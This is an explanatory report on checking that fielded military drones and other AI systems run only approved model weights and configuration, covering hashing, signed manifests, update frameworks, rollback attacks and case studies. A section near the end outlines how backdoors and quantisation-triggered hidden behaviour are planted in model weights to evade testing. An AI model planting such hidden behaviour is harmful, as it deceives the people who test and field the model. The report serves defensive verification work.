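# Verifying that fielded military systems run only approved model weights and configurations

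## What is approved, what is fielded, and how the two can differ

Before an armed force issues a weapon to its units, engineers test it, lawyers review it and officials approve it. An artillery shell in a depot is recognisably the same article that went through those steps. Software weakens the link. Two drones with the same airframe can carry different files, and where a drone uses machine learning, one changed file can alter which objects it picks out as targets while it looks exactly as before. Verification of fielded systems is the work of establishing that a device in use carries the software and settings that the responsible authority tested and authorised. (Military documents also use the word "verification" for the engineering tests that come before approval, which is a different job.)

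### A drone as the example

A small attack drone might carry a camera and a target-recognition model, which is software that takes in an image and outputs the type of object in it, with a score for how well the image fits that type. The model's weights are the numbers, usually millions of them, that determine how it turns the image into that output. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many labelled pictures until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Nobody can tell what the drone will recognise by reading the finished file.

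Configuration covers everything that shapes the system's behaviour besides the weights: the runtime code that feeds images to the model, mission data such as the search area, and settings. In systems built on language models, it also includes written prompts. The most important items on this drone are its confidence threshold, which is the lowest score at which the software will treat an object as a target, and its target library, which lists the object types that count as targets.

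The model uses its weights w to compute a type c and a score s between 0 and 1 for each object x. The software marks x as a target only if s is at least the threshold t and c is in the library L.

Suppose the authority approved a confidence threshold of t = 0.90 and a target library of three armoured vehicles. The drone's camera passes over a tractor under a tarpaulin, and the model labels it "self-propelled gun", one of the three, with a score of 0.84. The score is below the threshold, so the drone flies on. If t were lowered to 0.80, the same weights and image would produce a target. New weights that scored the tractor at 0.93 would also produce one at the approved threshold. Adding fuel lorries to the library could make a target of a lorry that the model had recognised correctly. A check of the weights file alone would catch only the new weights, so the approved baseline, meaning the exact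 set that the authority tested and authorised, has to include both weights and configuration.

The baseline may also need to include software that runs outside the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system. If that software runs on a server at a command post, a check of the drone's memory will miss it.

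### Who approves such a drone

The governing text in the United States is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The drone fits that definition if its crew sends it out to find any tank of a given model. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the individual vehicle and the drone only steers itself there.

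The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, or made available for operational use, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The first approval covers the design and plans and requires a preliminary legal review. The second requires a completed legal review and test results from realistic conditions. The officials must also confirm that cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms (measures against physical interference) are in place, as well as a system for monitoring changes in data inputs, environment and use.

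Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that engage materiel targets to defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Exempt systems still need a legal review, testing and ordinary acquisition approval. An approved baseline may therefore have been authorized by three of the department's most senior officials or by a service's own acquisition chain, and the system's configuration can determine which. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the senior review. If a service approved a drone as purely semi-autonomous and someone later switches off the setting that makes the operator choose the target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon that none of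 those senior officials reviewed.

The directive gives no method for showing that the files on a fielded weapon are the ones officials approved. It requires anti-tamper measures in proportion to the consequences of interference by unauthorised parties, and fresh approval for some modified systems, but it leaves technical detail to separate instructions on cybersecurity and programme protection. Outsiders have little chance of judging how well the files are checked in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

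In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a programme with no monitoring after deployment would have no obvious way to notice that a fielded copy had changed.

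The directive is due for an update. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to issue one and required annual reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no reissued text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without announcing it.

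Congress may put the review process into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote it into its draft of the annual defence bill in June (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But negotiators were still working on the final bill in November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, limited to counter-drone systems, that tells the services to reuse one another's clearances of a component or configuration. They may repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use only when a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reusing a clearance depends on knowing that the second service is running the configuration the first one cleared.

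### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Hegseth wants the department to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, and looking at a file of weights would reveal nothing. Computers therefore have to run the checks, which rest on a few ideas from ordinary computer security.

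A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing the last digit of just one of the drone's weights produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. Two different files could share a hash, since there are more possible files than possible hashes. But the chance for any given pair is about 1 in 2^256 (roughly 1 in 10^77), and nobody has published a practical way to construct such a pair for SHA-256.

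An authority can therefore describe its whole approved baseline in a manifest, which lists every file and its hash. Anyone holding the manifest can recompute the hashes on a drone and compare them with the list. The manifest is the weak point, because an enemy who can replace both it and the weights file will produce a drone that passes.

A digital signature makes changes to the manifest detectable. The authority generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Nobody knows a feasible way to work out the private key from the public one. To sign the manifest, the authority computes the manifest's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The drone's computer later recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If even one character of the manifest has changed,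 the test fails. A successful test shows that someone with the private key signed this exact manifest, but not that this person had the right to sign or that the approval still stands.

An enemy could replace the program on the drone that performs the test with one that always reports success. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too, so designers end the chain of checks in hardware. The manufacturer fixes a small piece of code and a public key (or the hash of one) into a chip so that later software cannot alter them. This component is called the root of trust, and every later check assumes that it behaves correctly. Nothing else on the drone can fully test that assumption, so confidence in it has to come from how the manufacturer designed, made and guarded the chip.

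### Four causes of a mismatch

Comparing hashes shows that a file differs from the approved one, but investigators have to determine the cause. The cause matters because a check that stops one kind of culprit can be useless against another.

Enemy tampering is the most obvious way a fielded system can differ from the approved one. An enemy who captures a drone, enters a depot or breaks into the network that distributes updates can swap the weights or lower the threshold. The main defence is secure boot, a start-up process that refuses software without a valid signature, with anti-tamper hardware to stop the enemy from bypassing it. Remote attestation, in which the device sends a distant verifier a signed report of what it is running, can alert the owner to tampering.

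An insider already has access that an enemy would have to steal. A technician who loads altered weights faces the same signature check as an outsider, but an employee who can use the signing key can bypass it, because the drone will accept anything signed with that key. The useful safeguards against that employee are organisational: requiring more than one person to approve every signature, and keeping a log that no single person can edit. The Department of Defense directive lists causes of weapon failure including human error, coding errors, enemy cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. The list is open-ended, but it does not include hostile insiders.

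A supplier may change the drone without ill intent. Suppose the company that trained the model finds that it misses vehicles in snow. The company retrains it, signs the new weights with its own key and sends them out. If the drone accepts the company's signature, it starts normally and the unit flies a model that no official has tested. Requiring a second signature from the approving authority would prevent this, and comparing the weights with the authority's own manifest would reveal it.

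The White House memorandum addresses the same risk mainly through contracts. It commits the government to ensuring that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that its personnel depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Parties could dispute whether a small update "materially" modifies a system, and a contract clause does not show what is installed on a particular drone. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, including methods for "conformity verification" of high-security AI systems, but it does not define "conformity verification".

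A fielded system can differ from the approved one because of an honest mistake. A unit may install last month's target library, or leave in place a threshold of 0.50 that was set for an exercise. An engineer might round the weights to shorter numbers so that the model will run on a cheaper chip, without thinking of this as a change to the model. Comparing every file with the current manifest before launch catches all of these errors. A signature check alone would miss the old library, because the authority once signed it. Security engineers call the return of a validly signed but no longer approved version a rollback, and an enemy or an insider can also cause one deliberately.

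There seem to be no public figures on how often each cause occurs. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That repository could eventually provide such figures.

### Three claims that "verified" can cover

Someone who calls a fielded model "verified" may mean that the system runs the approved version, that the approved version came from the stated training, or that the approved version behaves well. The technical checks provide evidence about only the first two claims.

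Hashes, signatures and start-up checks test whether the drone runs the approved version. They compare files without assessing what the files do.

The lineage of the approved weights is the record of the data, code and earlier models used to produce them. Suppose a contractor tells the authority that it trained the drone's model from scratch on army photographs, when it actually started from a model downloaded from the internet. The authority approves the file, the manifest lists its hash, and the weights on every drone in the fleet match. No inspection of the drones will expose the contractor's false statement. To detect it, an auditor needs records detailed enough to check or re-run the training.

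The principles that the Department of Defense directive applies to AI in weapons call for auditable data sources and design procedures, but they don't specify a form of proof. A newer Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires software teams to record models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But that requirement covers AI that the teams use to write or test software, so the weights inside the drone's own recognition model appear to fall outside it.

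Testing and legal review assess whether a model behaves well. Even if every file matches and the stated lineage is true, the model may still mistake tractors for guns or contain a hidden behaviour that no tester triggered. Test results apply to a drone in the field only if it runs the version that was tested. A drone that runs the supplier's retrained model has departed from its baseline because nobody with the authority to accept the change has done so, even though that model may well perform better in snow than the approved one.

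## Hashing weights and configuration files

A drone's recognition model may fit in one file, but larger models come as several. A language model that helps staff sort intelligence reports might include multiple weight files, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and settings files. If an authority signed each file separately, someone could combine last year's settings with this year's weights and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper with editors from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, therefore recommends a single signed manifest covering all the files.

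### From files to one top-level hash

Once a program has listed every file and its hash in the manifest, it hashes the manifest itself. This 64-character top-level hash identifies the entire baseline and is short enough for officials to print in an approval document. The entries need a fixed order and format, because two programs that arranged them differently would get different top-level hashes for the same files.

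A verifier should compare a device's files with the manifest and also look for files the manifest doesn't list, since an extra settings file could override an approved one if the runtime code loads it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises running the check as late as possible, ideally just before the computer loads the model from disk into memory. A disk check cannot catch later changes in memory.

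The time needed to hash a model's weights depends on the model's size and the processor's speed. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, fills 14 GB. Hashing it would take 7 seconds at 2 GB per second, or 70 seconds at 200 MB per second. Nobody would notice the delay on a headquarters server, but a crew that has to launch a drone under fire might be tempted to skip the check.

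The coalition also suggests hashing portions of a very large file separately, which lets several processors share the work. A common way to combine the results is a Merkle tree. A program cuts the 14 GB file into 14,000 chunks of 1 MB and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The program joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair to get 7,000 new hashes, then repeats this to get 3,500, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 14 rounds, because 14,000 lies between 2^13 (8,192) and 2^14 (16,384). A change to any bit of the file changes its chunk's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

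Checking one chunk requires only the chunk, the root and the sibling hash it was paired with at each level. The 14 sibling hashes are 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. The device hashes the chunk, combines the result with the first sibling and hashes again. It repeats this with each remaining sibling, then compares the final hash with the root. A drone that receives new weights over a poor radio link can find one damaged megabyte and request it again without waiting for all 14 GB.

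A unit in a hurry could also use the tree to test a random selection of chunks. This would expose a supplier's retrained model almost at once, because ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the file. It would be a poor defence against a careful enemy who altered a single chunk. Testing 100 of the 14,000 chunks would have only a 0.7% chance of finding the altered one.

### How hard it is to forge a match

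An enemy who wants to replace an approved file without changing its hash must find a different file with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance is a hash function's ability to withstand this attack. For an ideal 256-bit hash, the search would take about 2^256 attempts. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives a somewhat lower figure for SHA-256 because the work falls as the file grows. The strength in bits is 256 − L, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks. For a 14 GB file, L is about 28, so the search would take roughly 2^228 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

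A dishonest supplier has an easier task because it can prepare both files before submitting either. It can look for any two files with the same hash, called a collision, instead of having to match a given hash. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a collision becomes likely once n reaches roughly 2^128. An authority that cannot fully trust its supplier therefore needs a collision-resistant hash function. A computer that tried a billion billion files per second would need about 11 trillion years to reach 2^128, so SHA-256 is safe unless someone finds a faster way to produce collisions.

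Researchers found a way to make two different files share a hash under MD5, an older hash function that software companies once used widely. In *Vulnerability of software integrity and code signing applications to chosen-prefix collisions*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) started with two small programs, one that printed a greeting and stopped and one that printed a farewell repeatedly. They calculated 832 bytes to append to each program so that both had the same MD5 hash, which took a PlayStation 3 less than two days. The programs behaved as before, and a signature made for the first was also valid for the second. A supplier could have submitted the harmless program for approval and then shipped the other, but the method did not threaten files that nobody had prepared in this way.

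Weights would be a convenient place to hide such bytes because a weights file is already gigabytes of numbers that no inspector can read. The remedy is to use a hash function with no known shortcut and to be able to replace it, since a weapon that stays in service for thirty years may well outlast the hash function in its first manifest. For example, NIST disallowed SHA-1, which came after MD5, for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

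Stevens and colleagues also warned about comparing hashes by eye. An attacker can easily make the first and last three bytes of a hash match a given target, and at least two of the three researchers admitted that they usually checked only those bytes. A program should compare all 64 characters.

### One approved model, many builds

Even a small change to a file changes its hash. If an engineer converts the approved model to run on different hardware, the converted file will fail the comparison just as a sabotaged one would.

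Such conversions are routine. Quantisation rounds the weights to shorter numbers. Using 4 bits for each weight instead of 16 shrinks the 7 billion weights from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. A compiler may then translate the model into instructions for one type of processor, merging steps and rearranging the weights. Three levels of rounding and four types of processor would give twelve builds of the same model, each with its own weights file and hash. The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever produces a quantised, retrained or otherwise derived model must create a new signature for it. That signature identifies who made the build, but somebody with authority still has to decide whether to accept it.

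Officials could approve each build. Testers would run all twelve, and the authority would issue a manifest for each. This is slow, but the test results then apply to the exact files the drones carry.

The authority could instead approve the conversion. It would fix the conversion program and its settings, record their hashes, and have a second team repeat the conversion from the approved weights. If both teams get identical files, the build came from those weights by the approved method. The comparison works only if the conversion produces the same files every time. Some compilers try several versions of an operation on the target chip and keep the fastest, so two runs can produce different files unless engineers record those choices and reuse them.

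Even a repeatable conversion can change what the drone does. Small rounding errors across the model could lift a tractor's score from 0.89 to 0.91, past the confidence threshold of 0.90. Approving the conversion can simplify paperwork and tracing, but for a weapon it seems a poor substitute for testing each build.

### Why the manifest should include configuration

Two accidents show how much can go wrong when a program is intact but its data is not. On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a military transport aircraft, crashed near Seville during a test flight before delivery to Turkey, killing four of the six people on board. Three of its four engines had lost their calibration data. According to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, published early in the investigation, the data was unique to each engine and the engines' computers could not work without it. The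 pilots received no alert on the ground, and the first warning would have come at 120 metres.

Spanish military investigators later confirmed that the loss of data had compromised the engines. Their report is confidential, but *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) draws on extracts and on people familiar with the inquiry. A failed software installation had wiped the files for three engines, and the workers' later uploads did not restore them. In the air, the computers froze those engines at maximum power. When the crew reduced thrust to stay at the altitude that controllers had ordered, the engines locked at idle. The engine-makers had warned Airbus and the European safety regulator seven months earlier that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting technicians.

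A manifest that covered only the engine software could have matched on that aircraft, but if it had also listed the calibration files, a check before take-off would have exposed three missing entries. The calibration data differed from engine to engine, so no single list for the whole fleet could have contained the right values. The same problem arises with any drone whose camera has its own factory calibration, so an authority needs a separate list for each such aircraft alongside the common one.

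The second accident began with a file that arrived as intended. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for intruders. The program, or "sensor", includes AI models and changes only when the company issues a new release. Small configuration files, which the company calls channel files, specify the behaviour the sensor looks for, and CrowdStrike sends these out far more often. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company puts each Windows release through Microsoft's certification tests with the channel files current at the time. Later channel files therefore reach a certified program without having been part of its certification.

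On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a new version of one channel file with a rule that used a 21st input, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, Windows crashed. Earlier versions had never exposed the fault because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor didn't need to read it. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024).

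CrowdStrike withdrew the channel file after 78 minutes. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes the file as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". Customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind on the sensor itself, but they had no comparable control over channel files. Hashing only the sensor program would not have revealed the change that crashed the computers, whereas checking the channel files against a manifest of approved hashes would have flagged the new file as unapproved.

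A hash check would not have shown that CrowdStrike's faulty configuration file was dangerous, and a hurried official might have approved it. CrowdStrike's own validation program had passed the file because the program, like the file, assumed 21 inputs. Testers need to run new configuration files with the software that will read them. The company has since added such tests, begun releasing these updates in stages and given customers control over when they install them.

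Some military configuration changes too often for its hash to appear in a manifest that officials sign months in advance. A drone's search area, for example, may be different on every flight. A workable alternative is to approve limits on these settings. The manifest would still fix the weights, runtime code and target library. The commander would sign each mission file, and a rule in the approved code would reject any file that lowered the confidence threshold below 0.90 or extended the search area past a set boundary.

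### How election officials check voting machines

Armed forces rarely describe how they check software in the field. Gambling regulators run comparable checks on slot machines, and American election officials publish a good deal about their checks on voting equipment. Texas law requires county officials to compare the software on that equipment with a certified version.

According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a test laboratory produces the county's reference hashes during federal certification. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, passes them to the state, which sends them to the county in encrypted form. County staff check equipment when it arrives and check a sample of it before an election. The manufacturer doesn't supply the reference hashes, but it supplies the instructions for extracting and hashing the software and, in some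 cases, the comparison program. Staff can also compare hashes with an Excel formula.

Before an election, a county checks ten devices of each type or 5% of them, whichever is fewer. A county with 60 ballot-marking machines checks three. Any one of those checks will reveal the wrong version if all 60 have it, but if someone has tampered with a single machine, the county has a 5% chance of picking it. An army that sampled its drones this way would catch a bad fleet-wide update but miss most tampering with individual drones.

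The checking tool can also fail. In August 2020, Brian Mechler, an examiner for Texas, found a serious fault while following the procedure for voting equipment made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S). *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020) recounts that he overlooked the step of putting the trusted hashes on a USB drive with the manufacturer's checking script. The script had nothing to compare the machine's hashes with, but it still reported that the firmware matched.

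The script used diff, a standard program that lists the differences between two files, and reported a match whenever diff listed none. If one file was missing, diff listed no differences, so the script reported a match. The script ignored diff's error message, which was sent through a separate channel, and its numerical return code, which is 0 for identical files, 1 for different files and 2 for trouble. The scripts for several other ES&S machines had the same bug. Federal certification had missed it, which Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* calls unsurprising because testers tend to check whether a system works when people use it as intended.

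Mechler raised two further problems. ES&S staff had run the check for some customers, so the supplier was checking its own software. For the computers that manage elections, officials following the written procedure were to record a set of "golden" hashes just after installation and compare later results with those. This would detect later changes, but if the wrong software had been installed to begin with, every check would still pass. He still recommended certification, and urged counties to run the check themselves with a second person watching. Another Texas examiner, Tom Watson, warned that someone could easily edit the script to produce a false report.

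On machines from another manufacturer, Hart, an official can hold down a button to make the device calculate its own hashes and save them to a USB drive. This is quick and hard to get wrong. But altered software could store a short list of the approved version's hashes and save those to the drive instead. Andrew Appel, who examined a newer Hart system for Texas, noted that it allowed several ways of checking and suggested that the state recommend which to use.

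A military unit can easily guard against the ES&S bug by testing a checking tool before trusting it. The unit can give the tool a file with one altered bit, then a manifest with a missing entry, and confirm that the tool rejects both.

### Hidden behaviour in approved weights

A hash identifies a file but does not test how the model behaves, so any dangerous behaviour in the approved weights will be in every drone that passes the check. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. A producer can add test scores to a signed manifest, but the signature shows only who vouched for the scores and that nobody has changed them since.

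A backdoor is a response that someone trains a model to give only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have built many image classifiers with backdoors, typically by adding a small mark, such as a coloured square, to some of the training pictures and giving those pictures a false label. The model labels ordinary pictures correctly, so its test results look normal, but it gives the false label when the mark appears. An enemy who had planted such a backdoor in the drone's model could paint the mark on its tanks so that the drone would label them as lorries.

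Testers cannot find the trigger by trying every possibility. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30, and varying its colour, size or position adds more. Methods that look for traces of a backdoor in the weights or in the model's internal activity have caught some known types, but none can certify that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors.

An attacker can also hide harmful behaviour in a model so that it appears only after quantisation, which rounds the weights to shorter numbers. Researchers have produced models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once quantised. This is possible because many different values round to the same number. For example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1 when rounded to the nearest whole number. The attacker first trains the harmful behaviour into the model and notes what each weight will round to.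 They then retrain the model to behave well, while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to that same number. The full-precision model then passes its tests, but quantising it restores the harmful behaviour.

Repeating the conversion would not reveal the planted behaviour, because two honest teams using the approved program would get identical files that both contain it. Testers could discover it only by examining the rounded build itself, and they might still miss it if it also needed a trigger.

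## Signed releases and the rules for installing updates

Suppose officials have tested and approved the model that the supplier retrained to recognise vehicles in snow, but every drone in the fleet still carries the old weights. The authority has to deliver the new weights, and each drone's computer needs rules for telling an approved release from anything else it receives.

### One update, from approval to receipt

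The programme office, which buys and manages the drone, writes a manifest for the new baseline and adds a release number, say 42, and the types of drone and camera the release is for. Officials compare the manifest's top-level hash with the one in the test report, and the authority signs the manifest.

The files may then travel by satellite link, contractor's laptop or USB stick. The authority doesn't have to trust any of these to keep the files intact, because any change would make the signature or a hash check fail. But an enemy along the route can withhold the update. The Update Framework's *TUF spec*, an early text of a widely used design for secure updates, states that an attacker who controls a device's communications can always stop it from updating. The design is meant to ensure that the failure is noticed.

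When the files arrive, the drone's computer stores them in a spare area of memory beside the version in use. It checks the signature, the release number and the drone type, then hashes each file. If everything matches, it waits until the drone is on the ground and restarts from the new files. A self-test might run the model on a few stored pictures and compare its scores with those from the laboratory. If the test fails, the computer goes back to the old files. If it passes, the computer records release 42 as the current one.

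Finally, the drone sends a receipt, a list of its installed versions signed with its own key. Uptane's *Best Practices*, which advises carmakers on a similar system, says that each device's signing key should be unique and that a central inventory should hold the matching public keys. The programme office can use the receipts to see which drones still carry release 41. A receipt is fairly weak evidence, though, because altered software with access to the drone's key could sign a false one.

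### The OpenSSF format for signing models

On 4 April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. In June they published the signature format as a specification (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

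One signature covers a manifest of all the model's files. The signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers in that file. The innermost lists each model file's path and hash. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key. Red Hat's engineers demonstrated the method on a small IBM language model. After they signed the model and deleted one configuration file, they ran the check again and it failed.

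The simplest option for a signer is a bare key pair. A signer can also use a self-signed certificate, in which the key holder vouches for their own identity, or a certificate issued by a public authority or the organisation's own. This last option would suit an armed force that already issues certificates to its staff.

The fourth is "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a free public service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. An armed force could run a private copy of the service.

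The June 2025 format did not yet include signed, structured facts about a model, such as its version, its training data or the hardware used to train it. Maruseac and colleagues said that OpenSSF was working with the Coalition for Secure AI to add them. The parts that Maruseac and colleagues list do not include an expiry date or release counter. A drone programme could put both in an extra file, since the signature covers every file in the bundle, but the programme's own software would have to read and enforce them.

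Civilian companies have begun to use the format. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to HiddenLayer. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that recipients first decide which signers to trust, then trust a signer less if it is found to have made a false claim. That may be good enough for downloads from a public website, but it is too late for an army that has already fielded the model.

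### Why a valid signature is not enough

Release 41 keeps its valid signature after release 42 comes out, so an enemy who wants the drones to keep missing vehicles in snow can roll them back to release 41.

The usual defence against installing an older release is a counter. The IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, gives each manifest a number that increases with every release. The drone stores the highest number it has accepted and installs a release only if its number is higher, so a drone that has accepted release 42 will reject release 41.

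The rule works only if the drone keeps a record of n. According to the documentation on Docs.rs for one program that uses The Update Framework, the program stores its past records in a folder to detect rollback. If a programmer doesn't specify a permanent folder, the program creates a temporary one and deletes it afterwards, so the next run has no record of earlier releases. An enemy with physical access could also restore an old copy of the drone's memory, so n belongs in a hardware counter that can only count upwards.

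Counters make legitimate rollbacks slower. If release 42 turns out to mistake snowploughs for guns, the authority can't tell the drones to go back to 41. It has to sign the old files again as release 43. A thief who briefly held the signing key could do more damage by signing a release numbered 4,294,967,295. Because that is the largest number that fits in 32 bits, the drones would then reject every later release. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack.

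A counter doesn't protect a drone that never receives notice of release 43. In a freeze attack, an enemy blocks new messages and replays the last genuine one, so the drone appears up to date. Expiry dates limit how long this can go undetected. If the authority signs a short statement of the newest release every day, and each statement expires after seven days, the enemy can hide release 43 for at most a week before the drone's software reports a problem.

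The drone needs a trustworthy clock for this, because an enemy who can set the clock back can make an old statement look current. Uptane's guidance says a device must receive a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular statements the most controversial part of The Update Framework and says they address a narrow threat. The threat seems broader for a weapon, since an enemy at war would want the drone to keep running a flawed model. Commanders must also decide whether a drone may keep flying if its statement expires during a long mission.

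Revocation cancels a key that a thief has taken or that an employee should no longer use. The authority sends the drones a new list of valid keys, but it must stop a thief from doing the same. Release tools from FINOS, an open-source foundation for banks, show how The Update Framework prevents this. Each new list needs enough signatures to satisfy the old list's rules, so that the old key-holders must approve the change. It also needs enough to satisfy its own rules, which proves that the new key-holders have their keys.

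A device also has to process the lists in order without skipping any. A drone that sat in a depot through four key changes needs all four lists before it can install anything new. If the authority loses too many of its old keys, it can't sign a new list, and technicians might have to replace a part in every drone. Revoking a key casts doubt on the genuine releases signed with it, so the authority will usually have to sign those again.

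### The Update Framework and its version for vehicles

If one key signed everything described so far, anyone who stole it could forge all of it. The Update Framework divides the signing among four roles with separate keys: root, targets, snapshot and timestamp (*Roles and metadata*).

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with its keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Replace the other keys and take over the system |
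| Targets | The approved files and their hashes | List a bad file, but devices would ignore the list without new snapshot and timestamp statements |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | Almost nothing without the timestamp keys |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of the newest snapshot | Hide new releases until the snapshot itself expires |

The timestamp keys sign every day, so they have to be kept on a connected computer, where they are easiest to steal. The root keys might sign once a year and can be kept in a safe the rest of the time.

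Uptane adapts the design for cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses two collections of signed lists. The Image repository lists all the software the carmaker has approved, and the Director repository specifies which of that software each vehicle should install. In Uptane's example, a supplier finishes new software for an SUV's brakes, signs it and sends it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to the Image repository, with notes on which other software it needs or conflicts with, and then updates its inventory so that the Director can send the brake computer its instructions.

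A vehicle that runs the full checks installs only software listed by both the Director and the Image repository. The Director has to be online to answer each vehicle, so attackers are more likely to break into it, but they could then choose only among approved items. On the drone, the Image repository could hold the approved snow and desert models while the Director assigned one to each aircraft. An intruder in the Director could harm an Arctic unit by sending it desert models, but couldn't get it to install a model of their own.

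### Requiring several signatures

The Update Framework also lets each role require signatures from a minimum number of keys, called a threshold. Under a three-of-five rule, five people hold keys and at least three must sign.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of compromise during the drone's service, independently of the others. There are 10 ways to pick three keys out of five, 5 ways to pick four and 1 way to pick all five. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

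10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

A five-of-five rule would cut this to about 0.00003%, but one absent key-holder could then block an urgent fix. If each holder is unreachable one day in ten, the authority could not sign on 41% of days, compared with only 0.9% under a three-of-five rule.

The 0.12% figure is correct only if the keys are compromised independently, and real keys share weaknesses. All five may be stored in the same model of security device, where one flaw could expose them all. Five officers in one building may use the same login system or take orders from the same general. If there is a 1% chance of a single event that exposes all the keys, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Adding more keys of the same kind would barely reduce that risk.

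The key-holders can also all make the same mistake. If one computer prepares the release and shows everyone its hash, an attacker who controls that computer can get five honest key-holders to sign a bad file. At least some of the signers should compute the hash on separate equipment and compare it with the one in the test report.

Cryptographers also use "threshold signature" for a method in which several people jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature. The National Security Agency sets the cryptographic rules for American national security systems, and its *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists this method among those with no generally approved solution. The Update Framework collects separate signatures and counts them, so it doesn't need the joint method.

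### Logs that expose a one-off release

A signing threshold offers no protection if the key-holders agree to do something that others would object to. For example, a government could persuade a drone supplier to sign a model that ignores one type of tank, and to send it to only one export customer. The signatures would be valid, so the customer's drones would install it. Nobody else would receive the file, so nobody else could notice that it differs from the model other customers get.

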